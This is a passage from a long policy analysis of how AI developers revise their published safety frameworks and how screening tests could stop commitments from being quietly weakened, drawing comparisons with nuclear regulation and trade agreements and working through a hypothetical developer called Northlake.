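The argument also assumes that a vague promise escapes this cost, as Northlake's "substantially accelerates" does. Finally, it assumes that a precise promise earns little more goodwill than a vague one. The conclusion depends on this last assumption, which is the weakest. Suppose that promising to re-evaluate models every 6 months under C2 earns Northlake goodwill worth $10 million, while promising to do so "regularly" earns $8 million. Northlake sees a 30% chance that it will want a longer interval, and a review of that change would cost it $10 million in delays. Without a test, Northlake would make the precise promise. The test lowers that promise's expected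 value to $7 million (10 − 0.3 × 10), so Northlake writes "regularly" instead. If the vague promise earned only $6 million, Northlake would choose the precise one with or without the test.

Reputation could make that difference large. Customers, recruits and officials may reward a company for precise promises, particularly when organisations publish scores. The two companies at the top of SaferAI's ranking are also among the most closely watched. But a company earns a good score for making a promise, whether or not it keeps it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies under less pressure to carry out their commitments find it easier to publish ambitious ones.

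Legal minimums limit how vague a developer can be by requiring it to address certain topics, but they do less to make its commitments precise. California's SB 53 may even discourage precision, because a developer faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and it is easier to prove that a company missed a six-month deadline than that it failed to test "regularly". The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that detailed commitments can create liability, but regard that liability as the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide.

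A developer may also want its own practices to become the model for future rules. Legislators can copy a precise commitment more easily than a general aspiration, so a company with strong practices has a reason to write them down in detail. A company that hopes to avoid regulation has a reason to stay vague, because a detailed commitment shows that the practice is feasible.

The ratchet effect does less damage here than in Weitzman's factory, where the manager produces less. A test based on a policy's text discourages precise promises but not the work itself, so Northlake could re-evaluate its models every month while promising only to do so "regularly". Google DeepMind and xAI faced no screening test when they made their changes, so the ratchet effect can't explain those changes, and it remains a prediction for safety frameworks.

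### Taking detail out of the baseline

Nuclear operators have a procedure for making their baseline less detailed. An operator with a very detailed safety analysis report has to consider the 50.59 rule more often. NEI 98-03, the Nuclear Energy Institute's guidelines for updating these reports, lets operators remove obsolete or redundant information and excessive detail. The NRC endorsed the guidelines in 1999.

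Removing the text is not itself a change to the plant, so it doesn't go through the 50.59 process. If a report gives a valve's manufacturer and closing time, the operator may be able to delete the manufacturer's name and later buy from another company without a 50.59 evaluation, as long as the new valve does the same job. The operator could not delete the closing time if the accident analysis relied on it.

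The guidelines work because regulations specify what the report must contain, including the plant's design bases, operating limits and safety analyses. Operators can remove other details but not this required content, and they are expected to tell the NRC what they have removed. Safety frameworks have no comparable required content. When Google DeepMind deleted "e.g. 2x", the detail it removed was more like a valve's closing time, which affects safety, than the name of the valve's manufacturer.

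Trade agreements let governments promise less than they practise. Members of the World Trade Organization agree to maximum tariffs, called bound rates, but can charge less. India's bound rates average about 50%, while the tariffs it normally charges average under 20%. It could more than double its average tariff without breaking its promise. To raise a tariff above its bound rate, it would have to negotiate with its trading partners and usually compensate them.

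High bound rates still have some value. They rule out the most extreme increases, and governments that wouldn't have promised to keep their current rates did agree to a ceiling. xAI's old limit on dishonesty was useful in the same modest way. But someone who looked only at bound rates would see no change if a country doubled the rate it charged, just as a reader of Northlake's vague C5 would see no change as the company moved from a doubling to a tripling.

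### Designs that resist vagueness

A regulator could require a minimum of detail before a text can serve as a baseline. Reviewers could give Northlake several cases and have it publish an answer to each, so that it would not have to put a number in every commitment. For example, Northlake might answer that a speed-up of 1.5 times is not "substantial" but one of 2 times is. The answers would become part of the baseline. If Northlake answered "it depends" to most of the cases, the commitment would be too vague to accept.

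A strict minimum standard could lead developers to leave out any topic they can't yet describe precisely. Cohere already excludes AI autonomy from its framework, saying that research on the subject is immature. The SaferAI scores suggest where such a minimum is realistic. On governance, the best existing passages would earn 75%, so regulators could reasonably ask every company to say who makes a decision and who can overrule it. On risk analysis, they would earn only 39%, which may mean that nobody yet knows how to write good thresholds.

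New topics therefore need some allowance for vague wording. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned models "illustrative only" in version 3.0, and wrote that automated monitoring "may be applied". Seven months later, in version 3.1, it turned the first of these thresholds into a tracked level and promised periodic risk assessments for any model that reaches it. A rule that required precision from the start might have kept the earlier passage out of the framework. A developer could instead label such a passage exploratory and set a date by which it must either make the passage precise or publicly withdraw it.

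Counting a loss of detail as a weakening would take less work. Any revision that makes a settled case unclear would go to review, so the rule would have caught the changes to both Google DeepMind's threshold and xAI's dishonesty limit. It would not address text that was vague from the start, and it would make developers wary of including details they may later want to remove. An exception like the one in NEI 98-03 would reduce that worry. For example, Northlake could delete the name of the software it uses to log evaluations, because no answer about C2 depends on it.

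Reading unclear text against the company that wrote it works better for ambiguity than for vagueness. Reviewers can pick the stricter of two meanings of "employee", but the strictest reasonable meaning of "substantially" might be 20% or 50%, so they would have to invent a threshold that Northlake never proposed. The rule has no effect on "may", which is already clear. The rule gives developers a reason to be precise, but also a reason to say nothing about difficult subjects, especially where they could be fined under a reading they didn't foresee.

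None of these rules catches a company whose practice becomes weaker while its text stays the same. To catch that, the test needs the developer's documented practice as a second baseline. Northlake would state in each model's safety report how it had applied C5. If it treated a doubling as substantial in one report and required a tripling in the next, that 50% change would go to review even though the framework's text had not changed.

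It can be hard to tell what counts as a practice. The SaferAI researchers left model reports out of their scoring partly because a report may describe something a company did once. For instance, Anthropic described open-ended adversarial testing in 2022, and the researchers could not tell whether it was a lasting practice or a discontinued experiment. A test could count something as a practice only if the developer has done it for two major models in a row.

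A baseline based on practice also brings back the original form of Weitzman's problem, because extra work today raises the minimum required later. Northlake might run an additional test on one model without disclosing it, or skip the test. Some trade agreements have a similar drawback. Under the CPTPP, a trade pact among mostly Pacific countries, a government that relaxes certain listed restrictions on foreign investors or service companies generally cannot tighten them again, so it may hesitate to experiment.

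The drawback is smaller if practice serves as a baseline only where the text is vague. If C5 said "doubles", the text alone would be the standard, and Northlake could apply its top safeguards earlier for one model without having to do so for the next. If C5 said "substantially accelerates", each report would help define those words, and Northlake would have to report how it had applied them. A developer that wanted to stay free to do extra work could then write a precise commitment.

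## Who applies the test and how wrong answers are caught

Northlake's model reports could show that its staff had moved from a doubling to a tripling, but this would help only if somebody read them and was willing to object. Every other defence also needs a person who compares the texts and answers honestly. Northlake's own staff could do this and keep records for later inspection. An independent body could screen each revision before it takes effect. Or Northlake could revise freely and leave outsiders to compare the versions after publication.

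| Tactic | Northlake's staff | Independent body | Outsiders, after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Can see it, including plans for later steps | Can see it if the body keeps the last reviewed text | Can see it if old versions stay online |
| Calling a change a clarification | Can see it, and know how the company applied the old words | Can see it, except where the meaning depended on past practice | Same as the independent body, but with less access |
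| Moving a commitment | Can see it wherever the commitment goes | Can see it only if the body may read the destination | Can see moves between public documents |
| Timing | Know the test results and the drafts | Knows the dates, and the results if Northlake shares them | Know only the dates |
| Vague commitments | Know how the company applies them | Can see vague wording, but needs records to see practice drift | Can see vague wording, and drift only if reports reveal it |

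Northlake's staff can see all five tactics best, but deciding that a revision needs review may delay their own company's launch. Outsiders know the least but don't have this conflict of interest.

### How nuclear operators check themselves

US nuclear operators apply the 50.59 rule to their own changes. According to the eCFR, they must keep records of plant changes, including the written evaluations, until the licence ends, and records of procedure changes for five years. An inspector can therefore ask, years later, why an engineer decided that a slower pump didn't matter.

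NRC inspectors check a sample of these decisions. In 2006 the NRC had them read at least six full evaluations at a site with two reactors, along with 12 decisions that no evaluation was needed. Reading more of the second kind makes sense, because an operator that wanted to avoid scrutiny would try to end the review at the screening step.

Inspectors rarely find mistakes. From 2013 to 2017 they examined 3,376 samples and reported 94 findings, or 2.8%, according to figures in the NRC's *Inspection Procedure Assessment Summary and Outline of Proposed Changes* (2019). All the findings were in the lowest categories of significance.

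That could mean that operators are careful or that inspectors miss problems. Some of the figures support the second explanation. In 2014, inspectors in one NRC region reported findings in 5.4% of their samples, while those in another reported none. In December 2016 the NRC halved the time for these inspections, and the rate of findings fell from 3.3% in 2016 to 1.3% in 2017. Regional staff blamed the shorter inspections. But the NRC had also moved the inspection of permanent plant modifications into a different procedure, so inspectors may have recorded some findings there instead.

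The sample has since shrunk. The NRC procedure of 2016 required inspectors to review at least 18 evaluations, screenings or similar decisions. NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025) required seven every four years, as part of a larger inspection. Since July 2026, under NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026), a smaller team has visited every three years and may choose whether to look at 50.59 records. Of the procedure's five example inspection plans, three set aside five hours for one such record and two include none.

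### What went wrong at Millstone

Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone, in Connecticut. When a reactor needs new fuel, operators move some or all of the old fuel into a pool of cooling water. In October 1993 the company reported that Unit 1 had operated outside its design basis during refuelling, partly because of how much fuel staff moved into the pool. According to *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (Thompson, 1997), a paper by the acting executive director of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), NRC inspectors pursued the matter from April 1994, and in 1995 the company applied for permission to routinely move all of the fuel into the pool.

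In August 1995 the NRC received a petition to shut down Unit 1. One of the petitioners was George Galatis, an engineer at the company. Investigators then found that refuelling might not have matched the safety report, according to NRC's *Reactor Operation Inconsistent with the Updated Final Safety Analysis Report* (1996). The NRC's chairman asked her staff why the agency hadn't recognised the problem earlier.

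The company investigated and found errors and omissions in its safety report. It also found that its procedures would not have kept the report accurate even if staff had followed them exactly. An engineer who screened a change against that report could have answered every question carefully and still been wrong.

The violations listed in NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) include several that resemble the tactics in earlier sections:

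- From 1988 to 1995, Unit 1's fuel pool lacked the diffusers that the safety report described. The company had evaluated the project that removed them, but the evaluation did not address their removal.
- In 1990, staff at Unit 3 disabled part of an automatic start for some cooling-water pumps and added instructions for operators to start them by hand. They later deleted those instructions without a written evaluation.
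- Unit 3's safety report described a backup pump that would start automatically if the plant lost power, which it did not do. The company deleted the description without a written evaluation.
- At Unit 1, the company let the system for radioactive liquid waste deteriorate for years. The NRC treated this inaction as a decision to run the plant differently from the report.

The Unit 3 pump instructions show how splitting can happen without a plan. The first change was tolerable partly because of the instructions, and whoever deleted them may not have known why they were there. The deleted description is closer to a vague baseline, since the company fixed the mismatch by changing the text. Nobody edited anything in the case of the waste system, so a test that runs only on revisions would have missed it.

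The NRC found no actual harm to the public. It blamed managers for failing to set high standards or encourage workers to report safety problems. The company's auditors had often found weaknesses, but managers were slow to respond. Since 1993 the agency had also penalised the company three times for discriminating against employees who raised concerns. It proposed a fine of $2.1 million, and all three reactors stayed shut until the company could show it had fixed its programmes.

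Other operators had a milder version of the same problem. In early 1996 the NRC told its inspectors to compare each plant with its safety report during routine visits. Taylor (1996) told the commissioners in *Final Safety Analysis Report Inspection Results and Planned Improvements* that inspectors had recorded 219 discrepancies in three months, at more than 85% of plants. NRC staff found about two-thirds of them, and the operators found the rest. About 85% were minor. Eight were serious enough for the agency to consider stronger penalties, and poor 50.59 work was a significant cause of seven of those.

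Most of the errors from self-screening were small, but a few were serious, and operators had often left those uncorrected for years. Inspectors found many of the errors quickly once the NRC told them to look. Later failures, such as those of the steam generators at San Onofre, suggest that the attention after Millstone did not solve the problem permanently.

### Who approves revisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

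AI developers already decide for themselves how much scrutiny a revision gets. Section 7 of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lets the Safety Advisory Group and several executives propose updates, while the legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are required. OpenAI presents "material updates" to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

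OpenAI does not define "material" in that section or name the person who decides whether an update is material. If the legal department judges an update immaterial, OpenAI does not have to tell either board. The section also does not require either board to approve a material update or see it before it takes effect.

OpenAI also promises to assess the framework at least once a year. If it finds that it has not followed the framework, it will draft and carry out a remediation plan for the purposes of the EU Code, and update the framework "as appropriate". Updating the framework is sensible when the text was wrong, but this provision would also allow OpenAI to change the text to match its practice, as Millstone's operator did with the backup pump.

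Anthropic's process is stronger in one respect, because its board must approve every change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, whether or not anyone considers the change material. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer helps to propose changes to the policy and also makes judgement calls about how to interpret it. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

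A reviewer with that brief could confirm that the board approved version 3.1 and that the changelog came out on time. Anthropic described the changes in that version as "mostly clarificatory", while acknowledging some substantive ones. Zhu counted five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. An inspector of self-screening would need to ask whether "mostly clarificatory" was a fair description, but the yearly review doesn't cover that question.

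Anthropic's staff may be a better check. They can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, to more than one possible recipient. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to let its contracts stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Millstone shows why these protections matter. But the reporting channel is for noncompliance, and a revision that weakens the policy may comply with it even if the change is badly described.

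### Screening by an independent body

The NRC lets operators screen their own changes largely because there are so many. AI developers revise their frameworks far less often. Zhu found only 12 pairs of consecutive versions across all developers, so a small independent team could read every revision. Some would still take a lot of work, since version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contained 86 material changes.

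The team would have to be independent in practice. Anthropic has written useful criteria for reviewers of its risk reports. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its employees, and their organisation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for income. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve them.

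In a comparable arrangement at Millstone, the NRC ordered an outside check of the plant's design before its three idle reactors could restart. At Unit 3, the company selected an engineering firm, Sargent & Lundy, subject to the agency's approval. The check did not have to cover every system in detail. According to the NRC (1998), the firm reviewed 15 of 88 important systems in detail and did lighter checks on others.

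An independent screener of AI frameworks could read every revision in full, but it would know little about the company behind the text. To catch a commitment that had moved to an internal manual, or a limit that Northlake had raised after seeing a test score, it would need the right to ask for documents. No AI framework now gives an outside body that right over revisions.

### Outsiders who compare the texts

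Watchtower, the Midas Project's log of changes to AI companies' policies, is the closest thing to a permanent outside monitor. It costs developers nothing, and they cannot avoid it by calling an edit a clarification, because the log doesn't depend on their label. Of the people discussed here, only outside monitors would notice if a developer replaced a file without telling anyone.

Monitors can also compare a framework with what a company publishes about its models. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework at the time called for. OpenAI denied this, reading the passage as covering only models that can also work autonomously for long periods. Outsiders could raise the dispute from public documents but couldn't settle it, because it depended on what the company had meant.

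Outside monitors also find problems late. By the time one reports that Northlake has loosened C6, the model may already be on sale, and the monitor has no power to recall it. Outside monitors can still make it more likely that somebody catches a wrong answer, which matters if there is a penalty for giving one.

### When a wrong answer doesn't pay

A developer that screens itself has a reason to answer honestly if:

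chance of detection × penalty > gain from avoiding review

Suppose a review would take 20 days and the delay would cost Northlake $10 million. Northlake records 40 "no review needed" answers between inspections. Inspectors read 8 of them and recognise a wrong answer half the time they read one, so the chance of detecting it is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. The penalty would have to exceed $100 million for the expected penalty to be larger than the $10 million saved by skipping the review.

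At a 10% chance of detection, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million has an expected cost of $100,000, which Northlake would recover by avoiding about five hours of delay. Even if inspectors caught every wrong answer, the fine would be a tenth of the gain. The fine also might not apply, because SB 53 doesn't require a screening test. A prosecutor would have to argue that the wrong answer was a misleading statement, or that Northlake had failed to publish a material modification.

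Better detection helps but is not enough by itself. If Northlake had to publish every "no" with its reasons and a redline, outsiders could check all 40, and the chance of detection might rise to 60%. The penalty would still have to exceed about $16.7 million.

A consequence tied to the model would be a stronger deterrent. If a wrong "no" cancelled the revision and Northlake had to withdraw the model until reviewers had finished, the withdrawal would cost it the $10 million it had hoped to save, plus perhaps another $10 million in lost customers. With a 60% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be $12 million, more than Northlake would save by cheating. Millstone's operator was in a similar position, since the shutdown almost certainly cost it far more than the fine.

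These numbers are invented, and the gain from skipping a review of a minor commitment could be close to zero. Public embarrassment is also a penalty, though it is hard to quantify. A more serious limit is that the condition describes someone who weighs the gain against the penalty. Much of what went wrong at Millstone happened because staff misunderstood their own documents. A larger fine does little to correct mistakes that people don't know they are making, so someone has to check the answers.

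### What the new state laws add

Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly audits from 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts oversight in a new state office and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At a 10% chance of detection, a $3 million fine would add $300,000 to the expected cost of a wrong answer. California's 2026 auditor registry may help keep auditors independent, but it doesn't specify what they should examine.

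An auditor checking whether a company followed its framework will normally start from the text in force, so weakening the framework makes the audit easier to pass, just as it makes SB 53's duty to comply easier to meet. When Northlake revises its framework during the audited year, the auditor needs both versions to know which applied when, and so will at least see the change. But a compliance audit doesn't include judging whether Northlake should have sent the change to review.

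The auditor could redo some of the year's "no" answers from the two texts. This would add little work. The NRC plans on about five hours for each 50.59 record, so at that rate eight answers would take around 40 hours.

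## How the defences interact and what strict tests cost

If an auditor redoes Northlake's "no review needed" answers, giving a false one becomes risky. Northlake could respond by designing revisions that don't need review under the test's rules. Each defence changes which revisions qualify, so blocking one tactic can make another more attractive.

### Where the pressure goes

Anchored baselines make a precise number hard to loosen, as the ratchet principle predicts, so a developer gains by staying vague from the start. Leaving gaps in a framework has the same advantage. Anthropic's early policies left the higher safety levels, from ASL-4 upwards, largely undefined. Anthropic wrote that when it concluded it might be unable to meet them alone, it could have defined them "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve", but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. If a test passed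 every edit that left the settled cases unchanged, such a definition might have counted as a clarification, while the open rewrite Anthropic chose instead would have gone to review.

If Northlake has to list every edit to its framework and label each edit's direction, it can shorten the list by keeping less in the framework. Moving C3 to the Evaluation Standard adds one entry, "relocated", and later edits to C3 add none. The more detail the list requires, the more work Northlake saves by moving commitments out of the framework.

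A waiting period encourages developers to bundle revisions. If every revision has to wait 30 days, Northlake can collect a year's changes and wait only once, leaving outsiders 30 days to read eighty changes instead of five. The wait also gives Northlake a reason to loosen a limit before testing starts, in case a model fails. That revision would look better than one made after the results, but Northlake would have less evidence for it. A version lock similarly moves the rush to revise from the weeks before a release to the weeks before a training run.

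The NRC had to deal with this problem in its own rule. If 50.59 controlled changes to a plant but not to the calculations behind its safety report, an operator could adopt a method that gave lower doses, update the report, then alter the plant and show that the results still fitted the report. In its notice of the 1999 rule, the NRC gave this as a reason for treating the methods as part of the "facility", so that changing them also calls for an evaluation.

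A developer that cannot easily loosen its policy may also be tempted to avoid finding that a model has reached a threshold. According to GovAI, Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. A test that makes thresholds harder to loosen would prolong that incentive. Reviewers applying the test would not notice if the developer acted on it, because no commitment would have changed.

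### Five tactics against six designs

The marks below are judgements about how developers would probably respond, because nobody has tried any of these designs on a safety framework. Under the "detail rules", reviewers reject a first text that is too vague to settle a set of cases, any later loss of detail goes to review, and documented practice is the baseline where the text is vague.

| Design | Splitting | False clarification | Relocation | Timing | Vague first text |
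|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored baseline | Resists: small steps add up | Partly resists: keeps the old wording for comparison | No effect: later edits happen in another document | No effect: one 25% step still passes | Makes worse: precise numbers cost more to loosen |
| Closed clerical list and test cases | Partly resists: stops gradual rewording, but numbers keep their tolerance | Resists: the developer's label no longer decides | Makes worse: one move frees all later edits | Partly resists: late rewording waits for reviewers | Makes worse: less text means fewer reviews |
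| Register of commitments | Partly resists: shows the whole series | No effect: records words, not meanings | Resists: the test follows the commitment | No effect: delays nothing | Makes worse: a vague sentence is easier to leave off |
| Version lock | Partly resists: helps only later models | Partly resists: old wording still covers current models | Partly resists: works if the other document is locked too | Resists: a late change can't help the model | Makes worse: precise text binds a model for longer |
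| 30-day wait | Partly resists: each step costs a month | Partly resists: outsiders have time to object | Makes worse: other documents have no wait | Partly resists: stops late changes, but rewards early and bundled ones | Makes worse: practice can change without a wait |
| Detail rules | Partly resists: catch gradual shifts in practice | Partly resists: catch edits that unsettle a case | Makes worse: detail is safer in another document | No effect: dates don't matter | Partly resists: some vagueness has to stay for new topics |

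Five of the six designs make a vague first text more attractive, because a developer that starts vague never needs a revision, which leaves the other defences nothing to examine. Three designs encourage relocation, but this is easier to deal with because a register keeps the commitment under the test wherever it moves, which removes most of the benefit. Anyone who adopts a closed list or detail rules should therefore adopt a register at the same time.

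### One gamed revision

Suppose that last year Northlake raised the trigger in C1 from 4 times the effective compute to 5, without a review. It now has a model with 5.5 times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated, and it wants to release the model in ten days. The framework requires an evaluation, which takes six weeks, and testing by outsiders, whom nobody has hired. Northlake publishes one revision with three changes:

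- It raises the trigger in C1 from 5 to 6.
- It redefines authorised access in C4 as whatever an employee's account permits, and calls this a clarification.
- It moves C3 word for word into the Evaluation Standard, and calls this a reorganisation.

Three days later, Northlake edits the Evaluation Standard so that outsiders test only flagship models, and the new model isn't one.

Everything passes under the simple test. The rise in C1 is only 20%, and the test accepts the other two descriptions and doesn't cover the document edited later. Northlake releases the model on schedule without any evaluation or outside testing. C6 doesn't stop the release because it applies only to models above a capability threshold, and nobody has checked whether this one is above it.

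An anchored test compares the new trigger with the last reviewed value, 4. The change is 50%, so C1 goes to review, while C4 and C3 still pass. Northlake must now evaluate its model, unless it changes how it measures effective compute. The model used 2.5 times as much computing power as its predecessor, with algorithms 2.2 times as efficient, so its effective compute is 5.5 (2.5 × 2.2). Northlake could leave the trigger at 5 and "clarify" that gains from better training data don't count. If that lowers the efficiency gain to 1.8, effective compute falls to 4.5, and the model no longer needs an evaluation. C1's rolling change is then zero and its anchored change is 25%, still within the tolerance. This is the same trick as revising a plant's calculation methods first, so a test should treat the method of measurement as part of the commitment.

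The full combination uses all six designs. Changes to numbers go to review if they exceed 25% on either measure. Changes to wording go to a reviewer unless they are on the closed list, but a word-for-word move can skip review because the register keeps the commitment under the test. Any change that skips review takes effect after 30 days, and reviewed changes take effect on approval. Models already in development stay under the old text unless reviewers agree otherwise.

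C1 and C4 now go to review, and so would the redefinition of effective compute. The move of C3 passes, but the edit to the Evaluation Standard three days later does not. The version lock holds the model to the old C1 and C3, whatever reviewers decide about later models. Northlake has to evaluate the model and hire outside testers, so the release slips by at least a month. The old text already required that work, so the test has added no burden.

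### Three honest revisions

Strict tests also catch revisions that reviewers would approve. Suppose Northlake makes three more revisions, at different times and all in good faith:

- It adds an example to C1, explaining that twice the computing power and twice the efficiency make four times the effective compute.
- It ends a one-year trial in which it re-evaluated models every 4 months, and returns C2 to the 6 months that reviewers last approved.
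- Ten days before a release, it corrects C6 so that extracting facts from a school textbook no longer counts as a successful attack, and gives reviewers the transcripts.

Here a review counts as needless if reviewers approve the revision as written. This overstates the waste, since nobody can be sure they will approve it until they have looked at it.

| Change | Simple test | Anchored test | Full combination |
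|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed: C1 raised from 5 to 6 | Passes | Review | Review |
| Gamed: C4 "clarified" | Passes | Passes | Review |
| Gamed: C3 moved, then loosened | Passes | Passes | Review of the later edit |
| Honest: example added to C1 | Passes | Passes | Review |
| Honest: C2 returned from 4 months to 6 | Review | Review | Review |
| Honest: C6 corrected | Passes | Passes | Review |
| **Weakenings caught** | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
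| **Needless reviews** | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The simple test sends only one of the six changes to review, and that change is honest. The full combination catches every weakening but also sends every honest change to review, so it doesn't screen anything out on this sample. It would still let through a repaired link or a change in C2 from 6 months to 7.

The three needless reviews differ greatly in the burden they impose. A reviewer could check the new example in an hour, and no release depends on it. Northlake could have avoided the review of C2 by setting an end date for the trial. Nuclear operators complained about a similar problem during the 1998 consultation on 50.59. After a change that lowered a calculated dose, a later increase could need approval that it would not have needed without the earlier improvement.

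The correction to C6 is the expensive one because a release is waiting for it. If the review takes 20 days, the release slips by ten days. At the invented rate of $10 million for a 20-day delay, Northlake loses $5 million for making a justified correction. Reviewers could reduce this cost by prioritizing changes that affect an imminent release, but Northlake would then have a reason to submit its most doubtful changes just before a launch, when reviewers had the least time.

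### Why the NRC stopped requiring zero increase

Before 1999, an operator needed approval under 50.59 if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". In draft guidance in 1997, NRC staff took those words literally, so an operator needed approval if it was uncertain whether a change raised the probability of an accident. According to the NRC's 1998 proposal, this meant operators had to prove there could be no increase, even when nobody had reason to expect one.

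Operators had been reading the rule less strictly. The industry published its own guidance in 1989, which the NRC neither endorsed nor disapproved, and a 1997 revision called for approval only if an increase was discernible. The NRC concluded that the rule's words did not support this. According to the foreword of the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 96-07, Revision 1* (2000), the disagreement led to disputed inspection findings and became clear in 1996. Despite the strict wording, then, operators accepted small increases under guidance that the industry had written for itself.

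In March 1998 the agency's commissioners directed staff to allow "minimal increases" without approval, according to the NRC. According to the proposal that followed, a rule that was too strict would make operators and NRC staff spend time on changes that didn't matter, while one that was too loose could let safety margins erode without review, particularly through the cumulative effect of several changes.

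The final rule, published in October 1999, replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase", which is still the wording in the eCFR. The NRC wrote that the strict reading had created a "significant burden to the industry with no clear safety benefits". It argued that minimal increases would not have changed its original decision to license a plant. When licensing plants, it had sorted accidents into broad classes, such as those likely to happen more than once and those not expected in the plant's lifetime, so a slightly higher frequency within a class would have made no difference.

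The rule still restricts operators that are close to a limit, because without approval they may increase the dose by only 10% of the remaining gap. If the calculated dose is 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the limit is 300, that is at most 27.5 rem. If the dose to control-room staff is 4 rem and the limit is 5, it is only 0.1 rem.

The NRC also stopped using the term "unreviewed safety question" for changes that needed approval, because the term had led some operators to conclude that a change they judged safe could not need approval. A test for AI frameworks should avoid names that imply only unsafe changes need approval.

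Some commenters in 1998 found "minimal" too vague and wanted numbers for accident frequency. They suggested thresholds from a guide to probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of failures would damage a reactor. The NRC refused, partly because it had written that guide for changes its own staff would review. It also said that using such estimates in 50.59 would require more fundamental changes to the rule.

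In July 2026 the NRC proposed changes of that kind. The NRC (2026) announced them as part of a package covering almost every stage of a plant's life. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the proposal would make two changes to 50.59:

- Operators could choose to use risk estimates, such as the frequency of core damage, to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase. They would also have to consider safety margins and whether the plant still had several layers of protection.
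- Operators could make some changes to calculation methods without approval if they used an NRC-approved programme for checking their models.

The second change would partly reopen the route that the NRC closed in 1999. As a safeguard, the agency would approve the procedure for checking methods instead of approving each method. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in July that he aimed to have the commissioners review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The NRC had already moved in this direction in June by endorsing an industry method as an alternative to the 50.59 criteria, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reported that the package could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion, though 50.59 accounts for only part of it.

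This history is a good argument for letting small changes through, but a weaker one for a generous tolerance in AI frameworks. The NRC relaxed its rule after more than 30 years of experience and could measure many changes against fixed limits. Frameworks have existed only since 2023 and have few such limits. Developers also revise them rarely, so needless reviews would cost far less in total than they did for a fleet of nuclear plants.

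### Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0

When Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026, it argued that keeping a strict commitment had drawbacks. It had expected a model to cross each threshold clearly, giving it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high, and an extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Meanwhile, governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.

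The safeguards for more capable models were also a problem. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic decided to change the policy before its models reached those levels. According to GovAI's summary, the company reasoned that a developer that slowed down alone could let less responsible ones take the lead and lose its ability to do safety research.

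Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it by arguing that nobody can foresee the right safeguards years in advance, so a binding commitment may force a company to spend its effort on the wrong ones. He also felt that the old policy gave staff doing risk assessments a strong reason to find that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because the company would otherwise have had to slow down or pause. He doesn't think they made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove that pressure. He thinks ambitious but achievable goals motivate people better than goals they expect to miss.

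Karnofsky's point about pressure is a serious objection to strict tests, because a company that misjudges its own models is more dangerous than one that openly lowers its standards. But a company could relieve that pressure without removing a commitment, by letting outside assessors decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The assessors would need deep access to the model. Anthropic's commercial interest in the conclusion it reached doesn't make that conclusion wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to check it.

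Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, were initially rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the commitment and use its escape clause, or drop the commitment openly and add other measures. They thought using the escape clause would tempt Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk, and they preferred the third option. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models used only inside the company.

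They were still concerned that, without the pause commitment, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, although they had already doubted that it would ever pause. They also worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

### The objection that people relied on the old promise

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic should not pause merely because it once said it would, but he objects that people had relied on the promise. Some chose whether to support the company, or how much to criticise it, on the understanding that it would stop if its safeguards fell behind.

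He cites several statements by Anthropic's staff. Evan Hubinger, a researcher, once told a critic that the policy's conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a frequent critic of the company, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. After version 3.0 came out, Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that the early text and many staff statements had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He agreed that this deserved criticism.

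Anthropic can reply that every version allowed for revision and that the policy had an escape clause. Hubinger has said that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. But the escape clause applied when another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is now prepared to cross one first, which is a substantive change even for someone who had read the old text carefully.

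Mowshowitz also gives the company credit for announcing the change early. He thinks abandoning a commitment openly is more honest than silently breaking it later, and much better than changing the policy without notice just before a release.

Under the nuclear industry's procedure for changing voluntary promises, an operator considers whether the NRC relied on the promise. Reviewers of an AI framework could similarly ask which customers, employees or officials had relied on a commitment, and what the developer had told them. They would not find everything, because much of what Habryka describes took place in private conversations.

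### What a test can do about an open weakening

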